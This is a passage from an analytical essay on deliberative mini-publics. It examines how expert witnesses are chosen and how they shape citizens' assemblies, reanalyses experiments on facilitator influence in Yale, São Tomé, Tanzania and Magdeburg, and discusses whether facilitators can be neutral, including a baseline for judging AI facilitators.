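| | Read only | Read and discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet A | 50% | 58% |
| Booklet B | 49% | 50% |

In this invented example, a study that used only booklet A would find an effect of 8 points from discussion and 1 from reading. But discussion adds only 1 point with booklet B, so most of the 8-point effect depends on the booklet. Testing people who only read would hardly reveal this, because the booklets differ by 1 point among them and by 8 among people who also talked. An organizer with several hundred participants could run the discussion half of this design at a single event by giving different small groups different approved booklets.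 The main extra work would be writing and checking a second text.

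## Choosing the expert witnesses

Most mini-publics also hear experts in person. A speaker can answer questions that the booklet's writers didn't anticipate, which makes her more useful than a text but harder to check in advance. An advisory group can approve a booklet sentence by sentence, but for a speaker it can approve little more than a name and a topic. Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence*, argue that the validity of a mini-public depends heavily on how organizers select witnesses, and are surprised that researchers have largely neglected the subject.

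### Who picks the speakers

Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016–18 combined several methods of choosing speakers on abortion. Its chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, made the final choice. Five experts (two obstetricians, two constitutional lawyers and a medical lawyer) advised her on the programme and on possible speakers. Members asked in open feedback sessions for information and for particular kinds of speaker. Before the weekend with campaign groups, they filled in the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection Form List of Advocacy Interest Groups* (2017), naming three groups they wanted to hear on each side.

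Experts who advise an organizer tend to know people like themselves. Müller, Kennedy and Maher, in *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, note that academics set up or monitor many assemblies and may recommend their colleagues. Interested parties from opposing sides can block a one-sided panel, as the committees could in the Texas utility polls, but only groups organized enough to have a seat on such a committee can object. Assembly members have no colleagues to promote, but they know least about who is available and can't ask for a view they have never heard of. They often ask for a type of speaker, such as a doctor from a British clinic, and the organizer finds one.

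Outsiders can rarely check these choices. According to *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, nobody has published a detailed account of how assemblies identify and select experts. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement*, a comparison of the Irish climate assembly and a Dutch online exercise, found that experts also had significant roles in designing the process and formulating recommendations.

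### How experts influence a discussion

In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, Newig reviews 92 empirical studies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence what members discuss and recommend. He identifies five ways this happens. Experts frame the issue, for example as a matter of infections or of civil rights. Members may defer to a speaker's title instead of judging the argument. Experts can leave out studies that members don't know about. The topics an expert covers can fill the discussion, leaving less time for those she skipped. And facilitators often pass a group's questions to the experts or explain the answers afterward, so some of the experts' influence depends on the facilitators' wording.

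In Newig's view, whether influence is undue depends on the design of the process and its political context. The five routes matter most when time is short, when the subject is highly technical, and when organizers choose from a narrow range of experts or don't explain their choice. Members who had more time, competing experts and neutral facilitators were consistently able to reinterpret what experts told them and reach their own judgement.

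These conclusions are plausible, but the abstract of Newig's conference paper doesn't give the number of studies behind each condition or a test for distinguishing undue influence from learning. Assemblies with long timetables probably also have larger budgets and more careful organizers, so the extra time may not account for all of the benefit.

Müller and colleagues measured how experts influenced the agenda in the Irish assembly. They transcribed more than 380,000 words from its public sessions on four subjects and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text into themes based on which words occur together. They then compared the share of each expert's talk spent on a theme with that theme's share of later question sessions. When an expert spoke almost entirely about one theme, they estimated that the theme would take up about half of a later session. Opening speeches and voting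 procedures had no such effect. They conclude that experts structure the discussion but don't dominate it.

This is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem, because members were questioning people who had just spoken, and even a sceptical member would ask a pensions expert about pensions. Nobody recorded the small-group discussions, where members were more likely to be forming their views. Members also reacted less to female experts in two different analyses. A similar gap for academics appeared in only one of them, which is thin support for the researchers' advice to invite more practitioners.

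Müller and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Muradova and others, which found that members were more likely to recommend a proposal if several experts had repeated it. The members may have been deferring to the experts, or both groups may have recognized a good proposal.

### A Finnish experiment on COVID-19 policy

In March 2021, researchers in Finland tested whether the experts' field and the order of the hearings change opinions. They held an online mini-public on the country's COVID-19 restrictions and divided the participants into two groups that never met. Seventy people completed it. One group questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist on Saturday, then an epidemiologist and a doctor in charge of a city's pandemic response on Sunday. The other group questioned the same people in the reverse order. Participants received no lectures or booklet. They wrote their own questions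 in small groups, and the experts did not see the questions beforehand.

The two pairs of experts framed the issue differently. The lawyer and the sociologist stressed basic rights and inequality, while the health experts worried more about people who ignored the rules. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), that the government should rely on clear restrictions and orders instead of recommendations.

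| Group | Before | After Saturday | After Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and social experts first | 3.91 | 4.02 | 4.05 |
| Health experts first | 3.43 | 3.89 | 3.26 |

Support for orders in the second group rose after the health experts, then fell by more after the lawyer and the sociologist. Support in the first group hardly changed. On an index of support for five specific restrictions, which ran from 0 to 50, the groups' scores rose by 2.7 and 2.4 points over the whole period, partly because the pandemic was getting worse. The researchers found no systematic effect of the experts' fields or the sequence in which they appeared.

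But every participant had heard all four experts by Sunday evening, so the final answers can't show what would have happened if the organizers had left out one pair. Saturday's answers come closer to testing that, and on one question the health experts did move the people who heard them. The groups were also small. On the question in the table, the order effect is the difference between the two groups' total changes:

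order effect = 0.14 − (−0.17) = 0.31

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.16² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.58

The numbers under the square root are the standard errors of the two changes. The order effect could therefore be almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale, or there could be no effect.

The experiment fits Newig's review fairly well. It had two of the conditions he associates with stronger expert influence, a technical subject and only about four hours a day. Its experts also had competing priorities, and participants decided what to ask them. The second pair of experts reversed the clearest shift that the first pair produced, as one would expect if competition among experts is the main protection against their influence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that inviting only epidemiologists would be safe.

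### The Irish dispute over abortion

The Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution protected the life of the unborn and recognized the mother's equal right to life. The assembly's 99 members spent five weekends on it between November 2016 and April 2017. On the Saturday of the third weekend, in February, the Pro Life Campaign accused the chair of choosing an unbalanced set of speakers.

The Pro Life Campaign objected to two speakers in particular. Patricia Lohr was medical director of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, which provides abortions to Irish women, and Gilda Sedgh worked for the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization in New York. The campaign's spokeswoman, Cora Sherlock, called Lohr's appearance the "final straw", according to The Irish Times' *Pro Life Campaign says choice of speakers at Citizens’ Assembly not balanced*. She also complained that members had not heard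 from people who thought the amendment had been good for Ireland, including parents of children with Down syndrome, and wanted a full weekend set aside for them.

Laffoy answered that she had looked for experts who had taken no public position on the amendment. She had asked speakers connected with one side to present only facts, as RTÉ's *Chair of Citizens' Assembly defends selection of speakers* reported. She also said that members had requested this information. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly asks to hear from women who have had abortions* supports this, reporting that members had asked for representatives of British clinics, the Catholic Church, groups on both sides and somebody to speak about fathers' rights. Laffoy later said that leaving out Lohr and Sedgh's material would have been a "serious omission", so she and her critics were both arguing about what members would otherwise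 have missed.

I think the critics' complaint about the two speakers was weaker than the one about the programme. A doctor can describe a procedure accurately whoever employs her. Laffoy told a committee of Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017) that the second and third weekends had covered fatal foetal abnormalities, rape, international abortion trends and Irish women who travelled to Britain. Most of these subjects draw attention to hardship under the amendment, and none deals with what its supporters saw as its main benefit, the children born because of it. She said that members heard the facts without comment on the amendment's advantages or disadvantages, but the choice of facts can favour one side even without comment.

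The campaign groups presented in March. By my count from the Citizens' Assembly's *Fourth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment*, eight of the 17 groups opposed abortion, eight favoured wider access to it, and the other was the Church of Ireland. Many more had applied, and Laffoy said she weighed members' preferences, the relevance and novelty of each submission, and the balance between the sides. All 17 accepted, including groups that were unhappy with the process. In The Irish Catholic's *Pro-life groups invited to address the Citizens’ Assembly on abortion*, David Quinn of the Iona Institute, a Catholic think tank, said his group would raise its concerns about earlier speakers in its presentation. Family & Life criticized the invitations to Lohr and Sedgh from the platform, and Laffoy replied before taking questions. By appearing, the critics put their objection to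 the members, which they could not have done by boycotting the meeting.

Personal testimony was harder to balance. Members heard recordings of six women affected by the amendment, but none who regretted an abortion. The assembly said this reflected the submissions it had received, according to TheJournal.ie's *The Citizens' Assembly will NOT hear from a woman who regrets having* (2017). The organizers chose mainly from women who had written in, but they contacted a representative group to find someone for one situation they wanted to include. They could have done the same to find a woman with regrets. Women Hurt, a group opposed to abortion, spoke the next day but sent an American obstetrician.

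In April, 87% of the members voted against keeping the provision in full, and 64% recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. To reverse the 64% vote, about one voter in seven would have had to change sides. Nobody knows whether the weekend Sherlock wanted would have changed that many votes. The critics objected two months before the vote, which helps their case, but a campaign that expects to lose also has reason to attack the process early. Three opponents of abortion on the parliamentary committee that took up the recommendations later complained of an "extraordinary imbalance" among the committee's own guests, according to The Irish Times' *New citizens’ assembly sought by three members of Eighth committee*. One of them, Mattie McGrath, had objected in 2016 that two of the assembly's five expert advisers had already criticized the existing law.

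### A reluctant invitation in the Netherlands

The Dutch climate assembly of 2025 gave its members more control. They decided as far as possible what information they received and which experts and interested parties to invite, according to *The Experts the People Want* by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik. The economist Richard Tol was invited in February and spoke on 8 March in two one-hour conversations, but he writes in *Burgerberaad of boerenbedrog* (roughly "citizens' assembly or swindle") that some of the organizers clearly didn't want him there. He thinks members should have all the relevant information, with no filter for political colour.

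His account is one man's impression, and he did get his two hours, so whoever wanted him there prevailed. It still points to a limit on members' control. Even when members choose the experts, the staff arrange the invitations, the length of the sessions and the other speakers, so a reluctant organizer can make a speaker less prominent without refusing him. Only experts who were eventually invited can describe this, and those whom the staff never suggested may not know that they missed anything.

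### Balance when most experts agree

Balance is fairly easy to define when a dispute is about values. At the Irish assembly, one ethicist who opposed abortion and one who favoured women's autonomy spoke in the same session, and the organizers didn't need to count how many ethicists agreed with each. Balance is harder to define when the question is factual and the experts mostly agree. If 19 out of 20 specialists accept a claim and one rejects it, an organizer with an hour to fill has to decide how much of it to give each side.

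When 95% of experts hold one view, an organizer can divide an hour of testimony equally or in proportion. If each side gets 30 minutes, members will see two qualified people disagree and may conclude that the profession is split. Dividing the hour in proportion gives the majority 57 minutes and the dissenter three. This reflects expert opinion accurately, but the dissenter has too little time to explain an unfamiliar argument well enough for members to judge it. The organizer also has to decide which experts to count. Nearly all climate scientists might agree that a measure would cut emissions while economists were evenly divided on whether it was worth the cost, so the dissenters' share of the time would depend on which profession the organizer counted.

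Another option is to spend the hour only on the points that experts dispute. The organizer would put the agreed points in writing, with a note on how many specialists reject them and why. I prefer this because it uses members' time where their judgement is most needed. But somebody has to decide what is settled, and a sponsor could keep out an awkward argument by calling it settled. An advisory group drawn from opposing sides should approve the list of agreed points, as it does the booklet, and assembly members should be able to reopen a point.

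It also helps to tell members each speaker's role. At the Nuffield jury on assisted dying, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Speakers and jury sessions*, "informants" explained the range of views on a topic, while "advocates" gave their own opinion or their organization's. An organizer can then choose informants for accuracy and have equal numbers of advocates on each side. Laffoy made a similar distinction in Ireland, but her critics thought Lohr was an advocate whom she had presented as an informant. The labels work only if both sides agree on which speakers are informants and which are advocates.

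### Whether the public trusts experts whom citizens chose

Letting members choose the experts might also reassure people outside the assembly, who could suspect an organizer of using that choice to steer the result. Jacobs and colleagues tested this with a survey experiment about the Dutch assembly. Half the respondents read that the members had decided which information they received and which experts to invite. The other half read only that experts had informed the members. The researchers compared how much each group trusted the expert information.

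The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results. The second description leaves out who chose the experts, so some readers may have assumed that the members did, or not thought about it. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of mentioning that citizens chose the experts, but not how much less people would trust experts picked by a ministry.

Related evidence suggests that the effect may be small. In the Finnish survey on the climate jury, Himmelroos and colleagues told some respondents that the jurors had read balanced information and questioned seven experts. This made no significant difference to trust in the jury. They also cite an American study in which people considered a mini-public less legitimate after reading that it had heard advocates for and against a proposal. Perhaps the word "advocates" reminded those readers of party politics. If so, an organizer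 who publicizes a balanced panel could lose some of the trust that the balance was meant to build.

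## Experiments on how facilitators change group opinion

Members meet in small groups, each with its own facilitator, to discuss what the experts have told them. When members are assigned to groups at random, researchers can measure the facilitator effect, which is the part of a group's result that depends on who led it. They have found anything from a very large effect to none.

### A class that voted on its own coursework

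The clearest evidence comes from a politics course at Yale University in 2007. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, let 107 students choose first between three short papers and one short paper plus a long one, and then between a final exam on the whole course and a midterm followed by a shorter final. The majority's choice was binding for the whole class. A university ethics committee had approved the experiment, but the students did not know they were in one.

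The researchers divided the students into 24 groups of four to six. Each group discussed the papers for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams. Graduate students led the groups using scripts that the researchers assigned at random for each discussion. Some scripts were neutral. The others had three statements favouring one option, which the facilitator read at the start, halfway through and at the end. In one script, the facilitator said that coming up with ideas was the hardest part of writing a paper, and that the short paper could serve as a draft for the long one. Facilitators with an assigned opinion could also nod or shake their heads, but otherwise had to keep to the script.

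The table shows the share of students who favoured the less popular option in each vote. That option was the long paper in the first vote and the exam on the whole course in the second. The "before" figures come from a confidential survey.

| Facilitator's script | Long paper, before | Long paper, vote | Full exam, before | Full exam, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 17% | 10% | 6% |
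| Backed the popular option | 12% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Backed the unpopular option | 13% | 38% | 4% | 19% |

In the first vote, support for the long paper was 20.5 percentage points higher in groups whose facilitator backed it than in neutral groups. Backing the short papers raised support for them from 83% to 97%, but the effect was only weakly significant. In the second vote, facilitators who backed the unpopular exam cut support for the popular one from 94% to 74%. About 12 of those 20 points went to the unpopular exam, and the rest came from students becoming indifferent. Backing the popular exam made almost no difference, because nearly everybody in the neutral groups already voted for it.

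The survey shows that facilitators influenced opinion partly by keeping students from joining the majority. In neutral groups, support for the popular exam rose from 78% to 94% during the discussion, as undecided students and a few opponents came to support it. In groups whose facilitator argued for the other exam, support for the popular exam fell from 89% to 74%. Spada and Vreeland suggest that a facilitator may be especially effective at defending minority opinions against group pressure. Many organizers would want facilitators to do this, but in this experiment a random draw decided which opinions they defended. The facilitators did not change the class's final decision in either vote, because the researchers had balanced the scripts and the majorities were large.

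### How reliable the Yale result is

Spada and Vreeland assigned each script to a whole group, but calculated their standard errors as if the 107 students had made up their minds independently. They argue that no adjustment is necessary because they formed the groups at random. But random assignment only makes the groups similar before they talk. Students who then hear the same joke or the same persuasive classmate will tend to vote alike, so their votes aren't independent. Spada and Vreeland themselves cite three studies in which people moved toward the preference of their group.

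The usual correction depends on the average group size, *m*, and on the correlation between members of the same group, *ρ*, which runs from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). The uncertainty, or standard error, grows by the square root of the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of 4.5 people and an assumed correlation of 0.3, this gives:

1 + 3.5 × 0.3 = 2.05, and √2.05 ≈ 1.43

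The corrected standard errors are therefore about 43% larger than the published ones, so dividing a published t-value (the effect divided by its standard error) by 1.43 gives the corrected t-value. With only 24 groups, a t-value must be at least roughly 2.1 to pass the conventional 5% test. The table applies the correction to the effect of backing the long paper.

| Assumed correlation within groups | Increase in errors | t-value, simple comparison | t-value, allowing for initial opinions |
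|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | none | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 1.75 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 1.51 | 2.05 |

Nobody knows the true correlation. At 0.3, the simple comparison is no longer significant, but the comparison that adjusts for initial opinions still is. The adjusted comparison is the better test, because the groups that heard the case for the long paper began with fewer supporters of it than the neutral groups did. It gives an effect of 23 points. The effect of backing the unpopular exam also remains significant, with a corrected t-value of about 2.3. So the facilitators probably changed votes, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. At a correlation of 0.3, the plausible range for the 20.5-point difference is −9 to +50 points.

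The 14-point effect is much weaker. It falls to 7 points after allowing for initial opinions, and can't be distinguished from zero even with the published errors. In one model, the effect of backing the long paper is 57 points. That model adds controls for gender, year of study, sports team, class section and the balance of opinion in each group, which is a lot to estimate from 107 students. Adding these controls more than doubles the estimate, so it isn't safe to rely on.

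Settling the matter would take a much larger experiment. If opinion is evenly divided, groups average 4.5 members and the correlation within groups is 0.3, researchers would need about 45 groups for each script to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect. The Yale experiment had between seven and nine. Detecting a 5-point effect would take more than 700 groups for each script, so a typical mini-public with 10 or 20 tables cannot reliably detect a small facilitator effect in its own data.

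Spada and Vreeland think they underestimated the influence of real facilitators. The graduate students said they felt paralysed by the script, and one of the researchers had watched facilitators of public budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt people, shout, and warn that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects. But the estimate may be too high for a well-run assembly, because undergraduates may defer to graduate students and three prepared statements take up a good part of a 15-minute discussion.

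The scripts also combined an endorsement with an argument, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A student who switched because he hadn't thought of using one paper as a draft for the other had learned something useful. But students in neutral groups, who were choosing between the same options, were less likely to hear that argument, so the difference still counts as influence.

The researchers also varied how facilitators ran the discussion. They randomly gave some groups a strict rule that limited speaking time and gave everybody a turn before anyone spoke twice. In the first vote, this rule raised support for the long paper by 17 points, almost as much as having a facilitator who argued for it. It had no significant effect in the second vote, where the minority was so small that few groups had a dissenter to protect.

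### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off Central Africa, held public meetings across the country on its economic priorities, including how to spend future oil revenue. The organizers drew the discussion leaders from civil society groups and the public service, and assigned them to meetings at random. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) used this random assignment to test whether the leader affected a meeting's results. They found that leaders often accounted for more than a third of the variation in the results.

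That figure is an R², the share of the differences between meetings that can be predicted from knowing who led each one. It overstates the leaders' influence, because leaders would seem to explain some of the variation even if they had no effect. If every leader ran only one meeting, knowing the leader would predict every result perfectly, whether or not the leader had spoken. In general, with *L* leaders and *N* meetings, leaders who make no difference will still "explain" on average:

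(L − 1) / (N − 1)

The notes to the article put the number of leaders in some of its tests at between 30 and 40. If 35 leaders had run 150 meetings, then 34/149, or about 23%, would be the share expected by chance. A standard correction for this gives a better estimate of the leaders' real share:

1 − (1 − 1/3) × 149/115 ≈ 14%

The 150 is an assumption for illustration, and the answer depends on it. With 100 meetings, chance alone would produce 34%, which would account for the whole effect.

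There is still good evidence that leaders had some effect. Humphreys and colleagues also used a test that takes the number of leaders into account. After allowing for differences between locations, they could reject the idea that leaders made no difference on 9 of 12 questions at the 10% level, and on 7 at the 5% level. Chance would produce about one such result at either level. However, "over a third" probably overstates the size of the effect.

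The researchers interpret R² as a minimum for the leaders' power. In their model, a leader who dislikes the result that a group would otherwise reach can change it with probability *β*, and R² can never be larger than *β*. This limit holds for the true share of variation, but not for a share inflated by chance. As a rough guide, if leaders and groups are both evenly divided between two options, R² = β². A share of one third then means that a leader could overturn an unwelcome result 58% of the time, and a share of 14% means 37% of the time. Even 37% would be a lot of power for someone whose job is to chair a discussion.

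Leaders might have produced this pattern in three ways. They could have persuaded participants, participants could have held back views they thought the leader disliked, or the leader, who both chaired the meeting and reported the group's answers, could have reported them inaccurately. Humphreys and colleagues could not fully separate these, and say that a future experiment should have different people chair the meeting and report the answers. In their surveys of individuals, the average answer changed significantly on only one question, the preferred tax rate, which fell from 16% to 11%. This might mean that leaders influenced the reports more than they influenced the participants, but the same result would appear if leaders had pulled different groups in opposite directions.

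The group results tended to match the leaders' preferences. However, according to Spada and Vreeland, the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups might have influenced the leaders. Humphreys and colleagues call this explanation convoluted, because leaders would have to be very open to persuasion while participants responded only to traits such as a leader's age or sex, but they admit they can't rule it out.

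### No sign of an effect in Tanzania

A later experiment in Tanzania was partly a response to the São Tomé result. After the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues ran a national deliberative poll on how to use the revenue (*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, 2020). In April 2015, 370 people met for two days in Dar es Salaam, in 25 groups of about 15. The organizers trained and supervised the facilitators and told them to encourage people to speak but not to give their own opinions. Participants gave their final answers individually, by phone, some weeks later.

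The organizers assigned people and facilitators to groups at random, and had recorded the facilitators' own views beforehand. If facilitators influenced their groups, people whose facilitator favoured exporting gas should have ended up more favourable to exporting it. Sandefur and colleagues combined four topics and measured opinions on scales on which the spread of citizens' answers, the standard deviation, equals 1. A facilitator whose view was one point higher on the scale moved participants by 0.023 points, with a standard error of 0.026:

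0.023 ± 1.96 × 0.026, or from −0.03 to 0.07

The range includes zero, and its upper end is small. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one standard deviation equals 50 percentage points, so the estimate equals about 1 point and the upper end about 4. The participants could be persuaded, since the event as a whole moved average opinion by 0.27 standard deviations toward exporting gas and by 0.29 against distributing the revenue as cash. Differences between groups were no larger than chance would produce.

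This is better evidence than a merely "not significant" result, because the range is narrow enough to exclude anything like the Yale effect. But the test compares facilitators with one another, so it can't detect a lean that all of them shared. Humphreys and colleagues also note that, with their own method, finding no variation between leaders does not prove that leaders are unimportant. Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, is one of the four researchers, but they have published their data, so others can check the result.

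After each session, the facilitators and independent note takers answered some of the poll questions on behalf of the group, to test whether the facilitator's views affected accounts of the discussion. Sandefur and colleagues write that they found no relationship, but their table shows a significant one in one of the two sets of answers. In that set, groups whose facilitator favoured a policy were reported as less favourable to it (coefficient −0.35, standard error 0.11). The text and the table also differ on whether the facilitators or the note takers gave those answers.

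A biased facilitator would normally produce the opposite pattern. Perhaps people who knew they should be neutral overcorrected, or perhaps the result is a fluke. The error did not affect the poll, which used only the participants' own answers. In an assembly where the facilitator sums up the group's opinion for the plenary session, a similar error would reach the other members.

### Why the results differ

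The most obvious difference between the studies is whether the facilitator took a side. At Yale, groups voted differently when the facilitator did. In Tanzania, facilitators were told to keep quiet, and their views made no difference. According to Spada and Vreeland, Farrar and colleagues (2009) compared groups with active and passive facilitators, none of whom expressed their own views, and found no robust difference in participants' policy opinions. A facilitator who intervenes a lot therefore need not push a group in any direction, as long as she doesn't take sides.

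A stake in the outcome gives a facilitator a reason to take sides. The leaders in São Tomé included public officials discussing national priorities, and those in Porto Alegre worked for the government whose budget was under discussion. But the Yale facilitators had no stake in how undergraduates spent their term, and following a script was enough to shift group opinion. Using facilitators with no stake would remove a motive for influence, but they could still sway a group by saying what they think.

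Facilitators' authority may strengthen their influence. In a 2012 laboratory experiment by Park (also described by Spada and Vreeland), facilitators were more persuasive when participants saw them as more expert. This could help explain the large effects in São Tomé, where some of the leaders were officials, but not why the effects appeared on only some questions.

The effect of training is harder to judge. The Tanzanian organizers combined it with supervision, balanced briefing materials, a ban on expressing opinions, larger groups and individual answers. Any of these could account for the null result, and none of these studies varied them one at a time. The effect of scripts is also unclear, because they gave the Yale facilitators a way to influence participants but also limited how far they could go. Spada and Vreeland found no differences between the 12 facilitators, probably because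 they all read the same words. Facilitators without scripts can differ in charm, tact and persistence as well as opinion.

Individual, confidential answers protect against a facilitator misreporting the group's views, and such misreporting may have been a large part of the problem in São Tomé. They don't protect against persuasion, since the Yale students also voted in secret. Timing may also matter, because the Yale students voted minutes after the facilitator's last statement, while the Tanzanians answered weeks later, when the effect of a facilitator's remark might have worn off even if the effect of the arguments had not. Most assemblies vote at the end of a meeting, so their timing is closer to Yale's.

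### Different styles and no facilitator at all

A facilitator can also affect how much people's opinions change without favouring a side. In a 2005 experiment by Fulwider, cited by Spada and Vreeland, groups with a facilitator were more likely to change their opinions than groups without one. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk without help, but Strandberg and others reported in 2019 that a trained facilitator with discussion rules reduced this polarization. This may be one reason why deliberative polls rarely show the polarization that psychologists find in laboratory groups, which usually have no facilitator.

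Spada and Vreeland suspect that this is partly a facilitator effect. Professional facilitators train in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time, so they may favour agreement without meaning to. If so, comparing facilitators would not reveal the effect, because nearly all of them have had similar training.

The 2019 result comes from the review of earlier work in *Diversity in Facilitation* (von Schneidemesser, Oppold and Stasiak, 2023). The paper itself compares three ways of running a discussion. In June 2019, 17 residents of the German city of Magdeburg met in three groups to suggest how to make the city centre more attractive to pedestrians. Each group had the same question and materials, and three hours. The first group had no facilitator. In the second, a professional facilitator combined work in pairs, small groups and the whole group, and had participants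 phone acquaintances who might disagree with them. In the third, the facilitator used dynamic facilitation, in which each person speaks to the facilitator for as long as they like while the facilitator writes their points on flip charts and the others listen.

| | No facilitator | Mixed methods | Dynamic facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Time used | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 45 min |
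| Satisfaction | Lower | Highest | Lower |
| Notable result | A participant took charge | Greatest readiness to get involved in city development | Longest turns and fewest interruptions |

In the group without a facilitator, two participants soon took over the role. A man proposed a procedure, and the others went along with it, although some frowned or leaned away. He took 31% of the speaking time, more than anyone else. He also told a woman to take notes, saying that women mostly had better handwriting. As note taker, she kept the group on each heading of the form until she had enough detail to write down. Nobody had trained either of them or checked whether they had a stake in the outcome.

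The professionals did not make participation more equal. Speaking time was distributed similarly in all three groups, and in each group the two people who spoke least were women. Von Schneidemesser and colleagues found this surprising, particularly for dynamic facilitation, which protects each speaker's turn. People in the dynamic facilitation group also found it hardest to contribute their ideas, though they reported hearing the most varied perspectives.

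The study had only one group for each style, so any difference could be due to who was in each group. The researchers describe it as exploratory and did not measure whether opinions changed, so it provides no effect size. It is more useful as a description of how facilitators spend their time, and as a warning that a group with no appointed facilitator is still subject to influence.

### A baseline for human facilitators

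The table lists the effects from these studies, ordered from the tightest control over the facilitator to the loosest. The Tanzanian figures are the approximate percentage-point conversions described above.

| Condition | Best estimate | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained facilitator keeps her views to herself, people answer individually (Tanzania) | About 1 point toward her view, and at most about 4 | Fairly precise, but blind to a lean that all facilitators share |
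| Active or passive facilitator who expresses no view (Farrar and colleagues) | No robust difference | Consistent with Tanzania |
| Strict turn-taking rule instead of open discussion (Yale) | 17 points toward the minority in one vote, none in the other | Weak |
| Facilitator argues for an option that most people already support (Yale) | 3 to 14 points | Weak, and limited by how few people were left to persuade |
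| Facilitator argues for an unpopular option (Yale) | About 20 points | An effect is likely, but its size could be far smaller or larger |
| Leaders with possible stakes run the meeting and report its result (São Tomé) | Over a third of the variation, perhaps 14% after allowing for chance | An effect is well supported, but its size depends on the number of meetings |

The last row cannot be ranked against the Yale results because percentage points and shares of variation are different measures. A reasonable human baseline is a shift of 0 to 4 points for a trained facilitator who follows the rules and about 20 for one who openly argues for an unpopular option. An AI facilitator that shifts opinion by 3 points would be within the range of a good human one, and one that shifts it by 20 would resemble a human who had broken the rules.

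The upper figure comes from small groups of students and the lower one from a single national event, so neither can be assumed to hold for facilitation in general. The baseline also applies to the difference one facilitator makes in one group. In an event with 25 groups and 25 facilitators who lean in different directions, much of that difference averages out, but it would not if the same facilitator led every group.

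## Whether a facilitator can be neutral

The trained facilitators in Tanzania kept their opinions to themselves, and their groups barely moved toward those opinions. It is natural to call them neutral, which can mean at least three things. A facilitator might have no view on the question, have a view but not state it, or have no effect on the result.

Whether facilitators have views of their own does not by itself determine whether they influence participants. The Tanzanian facilitators had views but no detectable effect, while the Yale facilitators changed votes by reading out opinions that the researchers had assigned to them.

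"No effect" also needs a comparison. A group without a facilitator is a poor one, because a participant may take over, as a man did in Magdeburg. It makes more sense to compare a facilitator with others who have had the same training. If Y(f) is the share of a group who support a proposal after facilitator *f* has led the discussion, then neutrality in this sense means:

Y(f) = Y(g), for any two trained facilitators *f* and *g*

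This condition, like the Tanzanian test, can't reveal a lean that all facilitators share.

### Choices that state no view

Suppose six people are discussing a charge for driving into a city centre. Amira says that it would hurt night-shift workers, who have no bus home. Paul answers that the money could pay for more buses. Joan and Tom both raise their hands, and the facilitator calls on Joan, who agrees with Paul. The facilitator then says, "So the charge could work if the money goes into buses. Is that fair?" Several people nod. Only five minutes remain, so she moves on to the next question, and Tom never speaks.

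The facilitator has stated no view and could defend each step. But she chose Joan over Tom, and her summary turned Amira's objection into a condition for accepting the charge. She could have said, just as accurately, "So the charge would hurt people who have no bus. Is that fair?" The group might then have spent its last five minutes on exemptions.

Small choices like these can have lasting effects. *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology* (Anicker, 2023) applies the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of procedures to mini-publics. In that theory, people can reinterpret an earlier contribution a little but can't take it back, and whatever a group has settled narrows what is still open. Once the group has nodded at the first summary, Amira has to reopen a settled point to object again.

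### A duty, an ethic or a form of power

Organizers of deliberative polls, such as those in Tanzania, treat neutrality as a duty that facilitators can learn through training and supervision. The Commons Library's practitioner guide, *Facilitation skills for deliberative democracy*, calls for "strong neutrality around outcomes" because facilitators protect the legitimacy of a public reasoning process. If participants suspect that the facilitator wants a particular answer, they can't tell whether the arguments or her authority changed their minds.

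RegulationRoom, a Cornell University website where the public could discuss proposed US federal regulations, trained and supervised its moderators extensively. According to *The Magic Sauce* (Epstein and Leshed, 2016), an interview study of the moderators, they were graduate students, mostly in law, who learned to ask neutral, open-ended questions and followed a written protocol. They sent each draft reply to an instructor for approval until they had shown that they were proficient.

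Training may not produce uniform behaviour. Quick and Sandfort (2014), in *Learning to facilitate deliberation*, observed people learning the Art of Hosting, a facilitation approach, and found that they absorbed the techniques they were taught, then made some their own and dropped others. An organizer therefore can't infer how facilitators ran a discussion from what they were taught. Anicker argues that researchers who study mini-publics make a similar mistake when they infer good discussion from conditions such as the presence of moderators, without examining the conversation. He also doubts that moderators only ensure fair turns.

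A different answer comes from Colorado State University, where the Center for Public Deliberation trains students to lead public meetings. In *Democratic engagement through the ethic of passionate impartiality*, Sprain and Carcasson (2013) ask facilitators to be impartial about the solution but committed to a fair process, by which they mean including everyone, taking other people's reasons seriously and respecting good information. They accept that pure impartiality is impossible, and they allow a facilitator to depart from it when one of these values requires her to, as long as she does not favour an outcome.

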